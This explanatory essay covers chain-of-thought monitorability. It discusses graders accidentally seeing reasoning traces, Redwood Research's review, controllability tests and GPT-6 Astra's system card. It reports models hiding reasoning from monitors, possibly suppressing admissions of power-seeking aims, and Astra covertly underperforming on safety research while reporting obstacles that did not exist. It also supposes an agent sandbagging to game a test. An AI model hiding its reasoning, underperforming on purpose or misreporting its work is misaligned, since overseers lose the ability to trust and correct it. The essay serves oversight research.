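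Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Learning that OpenAI had trained on traces would have made the reviewer more worried about deploying these models, but the evidence removed about 80% of that added worry. A large effect on the graders would have shown up in the first comparison, and general damage to the traces would probably have lowered the monitorability score. The remaining worry is about effects too small or too rare for either measure to detect.

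### How a rare penalty could suppress a rare admission

Redwood's review gives an example. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 affected episodes, the model mentions in its trace that it has a goal of gaining power against its developers' wishes. The grader marks down those episodes and otherwise ignores the trace.

The comparison of graders would probably miss this. The reviewer guesses that two graders that cannot see the trace might disagree on 3% of answers, or 30 in 1,000, just because their instructions differ. If one of them also punished the single admission, they would disagree on about 31. On a scale from 0 to 1, that would lower the average score by at most 0.001.

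Training could still push hard against the admission. OpenAI has not published its exact method, but the one used for Scientific Judge shows how this could work. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and every answer is good enough to earn 1, but the grader gives one answer 0 because its trace contains the admission. The group's average is 0.875 and its standard deviation is about 0.33. Subtracting the average from each grade and dividing by the standard deviation gives about −2.65 for the answer with the admission and about +0.38 for each of the others. The penalty within such a group is equally strong even if such groups are rare.

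Over a long enough run, the model could learn never to mention the goal. The rest of its reasoning would stay the same, and so would a monitorability score based on other kinds of behavior.

The affected episodes would be a tiny share of the whole run:

$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.015 \times 0.001 = 1.5 \times 10^{-5}.$$

That is 15 episodes in a million. The review gives this product as $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, which is ten times too large. (A footnote uses $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ correctly for a different case, in which the trace changes the grader's score in 1% of affected episodes.)

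The correction weakens the argument only somewhat. If training involved ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses it might have, the correct rate gives 150 million tokens in episodes where the grader punished an admission, instead of 1.5 billion. The longest run that lukemarks and colleagues reported had 40,000 episodes, or 80 million tokens if episodes averaged 2,000 tokens each, and during that run the model stopped discussing most of its cheating. So 150 million tokens could be enough to have an effect, although the reviewer's guess about the size of OpenAI's run could be far off.

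The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the exposure made these models suppress mentions of such goals or of something similarly concerning. OpenAI staff said they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough traces, or had other models read enough, to know that the models were not making such admissions in the first place. A large search would probably find admissions that appeared in one in 1,000 traces, though less alarming ones might attract less attention.

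A monitor would probably still catch this model if it tried to do something damaging, because the model would still tend to reason about the action in its trace. But evidence about the model's aims would be lost. Developers could release a model with a bad aim because it no longer mentioned that aim in the one place it used to, and researchers would lose a chance to study how the aim arose.

The review also considers a weaker and more common effect, in which the grader might ignore the trace 99% of the time and otherwise move its score by one point out of ten. The reviewer expects that any dangerous damage from this would probably show up in the monitorability score.

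### Why laboratory experiments cannot settle the matter

To rule out harm, a developer would need to know how much weak pressure it takes to change a trace. The reviewer suggests a rule of thumb. Suppose that seeing the trace accounts for only a small part of the variation in reward. Then training on $N$ episodes changes the trace about as much as training on

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{trace}}}{\sigma_{\text{reward}}} \times N$$

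episodes in which the trace determines the whole reward. $\sigma_{\text{reward}}$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $\sigma_{\text{trace}}$ is the standard deviation of the part that comes from seeing the trace.

If the ratio is one in 10,000 and the grader scores 10 million exposed episodes, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1,000, which may be too few to have much effect. With a billion exposed episodes, it is 100,000, two and a half times as many as in the longest of those published runs. The same grader could therefore be harmless in one training run and harmful in another, and a reader who doesn't know $N$ can't tell which.

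OpenAI knows $N$ but treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. The reviewer thinks the run may have been so large that $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ of it would exceed the training in almost any published study of how quickly traces deteriorate. A tenth of that share would exceed the training in fewer studies. The rule itself is also uncertain, because it follows from the simplest form of reinforcement learning with small updates, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence on whether commercial training behaves that way.

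OpenAI's own experiments avoid part of this problem because the company could compare them with its actual training runs. The experiments usually had more exposed samples than those runs, so they are good evidence about the properties they tested. But some habits may be easier to change than others. Nearly every trace conveys some degree of confidence, so almost every sample gives training a chance to adjust it. An admission that appears once in 1,000 traces gives training far fewer chances, though the model may also need to change very little to drop it. An experiment on confidence can't show whether the rarity of the admission or the small size of the change matters more.

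The reviewer asked for experiments on rare admissions. OpenAI could start with a model that occasionally mentions a bad aim in its traces, train it with a grader that penalizes such mentions, and count how many episodes pass before they disappear. It could repeat this with models of several sizes, since a more capable model may need fewer examples to learn what the grader penalizes. The results would let the company say how close its own training came to suppressing such admissions, even if it kept the amount of that training secret.

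Until then, how reassuring the evidence is depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the case reasonable assuming the missing details favor the company, but "absolutely not convincing" assuming OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people. OpenAI deserves some credit for showing Redwood a draft and adding answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

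### Signs of damage in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's evidence is less reassuring. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can secretly complete a side task during its assigned work. Among attempts with long reasoning traces, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. In April, Anthropic described this as a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its trace, and said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August it believed the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, according to thezvi, though it saw no evidence that the traces had become less faithful.

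The test result alone doesn't establish the cause, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 and reinforcement learning can raise CoT controllability anyway. Minimal-LinuxBench is a private test of secret side tasks that Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model. Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse on it than the earlier Opus model, depending on the setting. Success rates were low on both tests.

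SHADE-Arena may also understate the problem. The secret task is in the model's prompt, which could make the model more likely to mention it than to mention a secret aim acquired in training. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these tests, so it could not rule out that the model was deliberately doing badly.

Anthropic also tested whether the traces carried hidden meaning by replacing the model's mathematical reasoning with a paraphrase. The model solved problems just as well, so it was not relying on a private code in the original wording. This is evidence that people can read the traces, but it doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of them.

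A reader's comment on Redwood Research's commentary suggests a better comparison. Graders saw the model's traces only in computer use, office work and some science tasks, so researchers could check whether the model controls its trace more easily in those areas than in software engineering. A larger gap than in earlier models would suggest that the exposure was responsible. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment can spread to tasks outside the training set.

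### How to find the exposure

The simplest check is to read what the graders receive. Redwood Research estimates that an audit of 100 random inputs would probably have caught the error behind the 8% figure, as long as the person reading them knew to look for traces. If a share $p$ of inputs contains a trace, the chance that 100 random inputs include at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^{100}.$$

At 8%, that is 99.98%. The next table applies the formula to the other disclosed estimates.

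| Model | Estimated share of exposed episodes | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |

An audit of this size would have found the larger leaks and probably missed the smallest. The earlier Opus 4.6 incident affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the audit would have had less than a 1% chance of detecting it. An auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an affected one. The incident could still have influenced the model's behavior, because it came near the end of training. Redwood Research suggests focusing some of the auditing on such influential stages. It also points out that a developer may not have a representative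 sample of its training tasks until it has trained a model on them.

A computer can test far more episodes than a person can read. For each finished episode, it changes only the trace and recalculates the reward. If the reward comes from deterministic code, any change in the reward means that the code read the trace.

A language-model grader needs repeated tests because it can give the same answer different scores. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a ten-point scale. An engineer who scores the original 20 times and the altered version 20 times should expect the two averages to differ by about 0.16 by chance. The engineer could easily detect a drop of one point, but not one of 0.05. Repeating the test on 1,000 episodes reduces the difference expected by chance to about 0.005, which makes even a drop of 0.05 easy to detect.

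The result also depends on what the engineer changes in the trace. A grader that penalizes only admissions of bad aims may give the same score if the engineer rewrites the arithmetic. To test the scenario in Redwood's review, the engineer should insert such an admission into many ordinary traces and see whether the scores fall. This would reveal a rare penalty without waiting for the model to trigger it, but it would not show whether the model had ever written such an admission itself.

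These checks take little work by the standards of a company training frontier models. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger Opus 4.6 error should have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, but guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and no one was responsible for making sure they all hid the trace. Anthropic also did not rely much on monitorability in its argument that the model was safe, so protecting traces was not among its top priorities.

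Anthropic's new controls are meant to reduce exposure to below 0.1% of episodes, according to the investment platform Webull. That would be a large improvement on 2.7%, but 0.1% of a run of 100 million episodes is still 100,000 episodes. Anthropic would therefore need to know what its graders do with the traces they receive, not only how many they receive.

### Habits inherited from earlier models

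Fixing the graders does not undo what a model has already learned, and later models may learn it too. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a new model to imitate examples, some of which come from older models. If an older model learned to leave certain thoughts out of its traces, its examples won't contain them, and the new model can learn to leave them out as well.

Anthropic says Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also applied filters with access to the reasoning trace to some of the transcripts it used for imitation. If such a filter removes every transcript in which a model mentions a bad aim, the next model can imitate only transcripts that don't mention one.

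OpenAI has also trained models on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood's reviewer thinks it plausible that this and feedback spillover affect monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did, so activists and company staff would be mistaken to focus too much on keeping graders away from traces. A commenter on the review added that training on an older model's outputs could do harm even if that model was perfectly candid, because tidy examples may teach the new model that its reasoning should look nice. The commenter was unsure how much this matters in practice.

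Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic in an appendix to the commentary. He guesses that the company's models put much less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. He puts more weight on feedback spillover, because he thinks Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the output and sometimes think in the output. He also suspects that some of the examples Claude models imitate show a model evidently reasoning about something without writing it in the trace. He thinks this mostly reduces how readily a model reasons in writing and doesn't make it better at hard reasoning that it keeps out of the trace.

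thezvi goes further and argues that Anthropic's errors permanently reduce how far anyone can rely on the traces of all its future models. That is too strong, since no one has measured how much of the habit survives from one model to the next, and a company could choose different examples. But inheritance does limit what OpenAI's best test can show. Repeating the training of GPT-5.4 Instant revealed the effect of exposure during that stage. If both versions began from a model that had already learned to leave something out, their monitorability scores would still match.

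## Whether unoptimized reasoning stays informative as models improve

Keeping graders away from reasoning traces is worth the lost training signal only while the traces remain informative. Evidence in December 2025 suggested that they would stay informative. By September 2026, however, the traces of OpenAI's best model were much less informative than its predecessor's, and OpenAI was fairly confident that direct grading of the traces was not the cause.

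### Measuring what a trace reveals

To measure monitorability, researchers need to know some fact about a model's behavior and then test whether a monitor can infer it. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how researchers learn that fact.

An *intervention* evaluation changes one thing in the prompt and asks the monitor to find its influence. In one example, a model answers cybersecurity questions, then answers them again with a warning that it won't be deployed if it knows a lot about the subject. If its accuracy falls, the warning is responsible, and the monitor should find signs of deliberate mistakes in the trace. The researchers tell the monitor in both cases that the model saw the warning, so only the trace can reveal the difference. They can't tell which wrong answers were deliberate, because models make honest mistakes too.

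A *process* evaluation uses problems with only a few possible routes to the answer. For example, a math problem may require the Chinese remainder theorem. If the model gets the right answer, it must have used the theorem, and the monitor should be able to see this in the trace.

An *outcome-property* evaluation starts with a fact that researchers can establish from the model's output. For example, they might give the model a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly. If the program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of the cheating.

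The score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

TPR is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks and clears 95% of honest answers scores 0.855, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If one answer in 100 is a hack, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its score on this measure is zero. (Intervention evaluations use an adapted version.)

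The first results were encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor, that longer traces generally revealed more, and that reading traces worked much better than reading only actions and final outputs. OpenAI also tracked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Average monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, although it fell on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning. OpenAI cautioned that two runs were limited evidence and that much larger ones might reduce monitorability.

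Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect a model reasoning about how to please the user. This matters for research funding because an agent that defers to its funding committee's tastes would be doing something similar.

### Measuring whether a model can change its trace

Most of those evaluations give the model no reason to hide anything from the monitor. CoT controllability, the model's ability to control what appears in its chain of thought, gives an early warning of what it could do if it had a reason. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, a test of this ability. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning trace. For example, the model may have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

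According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models followed instructions about their reasoning in less than 10% of their traces, but the same models followed instructions about their final output 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its trace that it had already used the word, then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

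Two press accounts describe models' control over their reasoning traces as low overall but disagree about the highest score. The Decoder reports 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, reports about 15.4%. Either figure would make the best model an exception. The lowest score was 0.1%, for DeepSeek R1. The accounts also give different test sizes, more than 14,000 tasks and more than 13,000, so they may describe different versions of the results.

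More reassuringly, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether the answer is right, reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The training that made models better at reasoning therefore seemed to make their reasoning harder to disguise. Larger open-weight models had more control than smaller ones, but longer traces and harder tasks reduced it.

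OpenAI began to publish the measure with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled 0.3% of its 10,000-character traces. Training had accidentally exposed some of this model's traces to graders, but evidently that had not taught it to control long traces on request. Nobody knew why the scores were so low, and the researchers had not tested whether further training could raise them. A low score doesn't guarantee an informative trace, since Yan and Hewitt found that models can leave hacking out of their traces without being told to.

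### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, contains a very different result. Longer traces are harder to control and Astra tends to write short ones, so OpenAI compared models on traces of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release, ran its own controllability test and also measured how well the models did mathematics without written reasoning.

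| Model | Traces altered as instructed, OpenAI | Traces altered as instructed, AISI | Mathematics horizon without a trace, AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% | 30.9 minutes |

The last column gives the difficulty, as a length of time, of competition problems that a model has a 50% chance of solving. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be inflated because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. The percentages differ considerably between the two controllability tests, but Astra had far more control in both. In OpenAI's test, control increased for all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction.

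In one published example, three models were told to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the question anyway. Astra described sunlight falling on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer, with nothing in its trace about how it had reached that answer.

Astra was also harder to monitor. When OpenAI reran its earlier evaluations, a monitor reading only the trace did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence, and sometimes writing almost nothing. In several tests, the gap closed when Astra wrote at length.

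In a test that adds a patient's opinion to a health question, the gap remained even in traces long enough to mention the opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what OpenAI calls an independent-looking rationale for them. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an overseer who read only the trace would have missed these admissions.

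OpenAI concludes that Astra could evade monitors of its trace in adversarial tests, where the company pushes the model to do so. It found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. It therefore suggests in its accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

OpenAI does not conclude that Astra routinely hides its reasoning in ordinary use. It was willing to release Astra because, in its other evaluations, the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. AISI makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability because it did not test whether the model actually evades monitors. OpenAI had not found the cause of the increase in controllability. It was fairly confident that direct grading had not put significant pressure on the traces, and quite confident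 that architectural changes had not caused the increase.

### How reinforcement learning can both lower and raise control

OpenAI followed this up with a broader study in November 2026. Pachocki and colleagues looked at four influences on monitorability: pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and data written by other models. They measured monitorability only indirectly, through how well a model works without a trace and through CoT controllability.

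Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved the models' ability to work without a trace. The measure of pretraining was *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

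Developers work hard to lower perplexity, so they can't easily avoid this loss of monitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and monitorability are strongly correlated, and asks all leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes text through the same layers several times before writing a token. With five passes, the 60-layer model in the earlier example could perform about 300 sequential steps per token instead of 60, so it would depend less on written reasoning.

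Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, according to the November claim, although reinforcement learning reduced it more than tenfold in the March result. OpenAI noted that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning "unlike previous models", so the effect seems to depend on the model or on the details of its training.

Trace length may explain part of the March result, since reinforcement learning often leads models to write longer traces, which are harder to control. It can't explain the Astra result, because OpenAI compared traces of similar length.

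A more promising explanation is that altering the trace hurts a model's performance less if the model doesn't need the trace. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems when it reasons freely, but only 30% when it is told to avoid the most useful words. Training that rewards correct answers will then favor ignoring the instruction. If a stronger model solves 80% either way, following the instruction doesn't lower its accuracy. OpenAI found that the rise in Astra's controllability correlated with the rise in what it could do without a trace, which fits this account.

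That would explain why training stopped discouraging control, but not why it began to encourage it. Perhaps rewards for following instructions in the output taught Astra to follow them in its trace as well, which would be a form of feedback spillover. No one has established either explanation.

Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, though they call their two measures imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. The trend is therefore better established for what models can do than for how often monitors will miss something important.

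### Altering a trace without being asked

A model that avoids a word in its trace because a user told it to is obeying an instruction rather than deceiving anyone. To hide misbehavior without being told to, it would also need a reason to hide it and some awareness that a monitor might read the trace. Researchers can introduce these conditions one at a time in experiments.

In one such experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target on an isolated system, because the model rarely did so on its own. A monitor that read only the trace flagged every successful attack when the instructions didn't mention a monitor. When they mentioned one but didn't ask Astra to hide anything, this monitor flagged substantially fewer, and Astra wrote much less. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack.

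The result was different in another experiment, where OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. The monitor detected about the same share of the deliberate mistakes whether or not Astra knew about it. That share fell below 11% only when the instructions explicitly told Astra to avoid detection, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Learning of a monitor is therefore sometimes enough to make Astra less candid, but not always, and in both experiments Astra had been told to misbehave.

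The most relevant evidence for research agents came from ordinary work. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety research tasks, or reporting obstacles that did not exist. thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that they then gave Astra matched programming tasks that the prompt framed as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. In most of the original sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors did not flag the behavior as misaligned.

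Nobody had told Astra to underperform or to conceal it, yet its trace left out the decision. That doesn't show the omission was deliberate. Marcus Williams, who worked on the evaluation, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra found the tasks suspicious and didn't want to refuse openly. The model may never have reasoned about this in words. Either way, overseers who relied on its trace would not have learned why the work was poor.

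OpenAI wrote in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not put a number on that limit. Its next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi expects that such monitoring already has little value where it matters, or soon will have little.

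That conclusion is too strong for work that needs long reasoning. OpenAI also asked GPT-6 Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while doing a programming task. It chose problems that took the model 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, so Astra needed its trace to solve them. A monitor with access to the trace and the actions always detected the extra work. However, the monitor had the advantage of having been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, and the test used the earlier Astra.

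### Consequences for the three views

If better models reason less in writing, a rule against optimizing traces could lose most of its value even when developers follow it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor catches 90 of every 100 hacks when nobody has graded the traces and 30 when somebody has. The rule then preserves 60 detections. If the monitor catches only 40 from a better model's ungraded traces, and still 30 from graded ones, the rule preserves only 10, while the developer gives up the same training signal.

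Astra's decline doesn't justify starting to grade traces, because grading could still make them worse, and long traces remain valuable for tasks that a model can't do without them. Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity still holds in this narrower form, but their argument from propensity looks considerably weaker.

Supporters of the first view can also protect traces in ways other than the rule. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model requires more computing and slightly reduces ability, a trade-off OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. A laboratory might well accept this for an agent that directs its research, since the agent makes few decisions and each one commits a lot of money. But OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once, so the size of the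 tax is uncertain.

Developers would also have to disclose what their new architectures do to traces. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who asked developers in 2025 to report such changes. OpenAI has now published a good deal of evidence about Astra, but outsiders can't check most of it. Redwood Research proposes that companies give independent experts the unredacted results, perhaps every six months, and that these experts run their own experiments and report to the public.

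If ungraded traces are deteriorating anyway, the case for training traces toward a better target is stronger, because a developer has less to lose by trying. Anwar and colleagues tested a reward for mutual information, which might well counteract empty traces, since an empty trace contains no information about the output. OpenAI says it is investigating training that encourages monitorability without encouraging obfuscation.

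It may help less with the independent-looking rationales in the health test, since a trace can predict an answer without mentioning what influenced that answer. Greater controllability could make this problem worse, because a model that can write its trace in almost any style on request may also more easily learn whatever style a reward favors, whether or not the content is true.

Tests that compare a model's choices are affected least if its reasoning becomes less informative. An intervention evaluation is a counterfactual test with a monitor added, and comparing the model's answers works even if the trace is blank. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to measure Astra's poor work on safety research, which the traces had mostly not revealed, by changing a task's description and comparing the results.

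Astra can deliberately perform badly when told to, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model doing so covertly. A deliberate failure often looks the same as an unintentional one if only the model's actions are visible. If a research agent recognized that a comparison between its chosen and rejected projects was a test, it could do careless work on the rejected ones and make its choices look better than they were. The laboratory would do better to give the rejected projects to people or to a different model.
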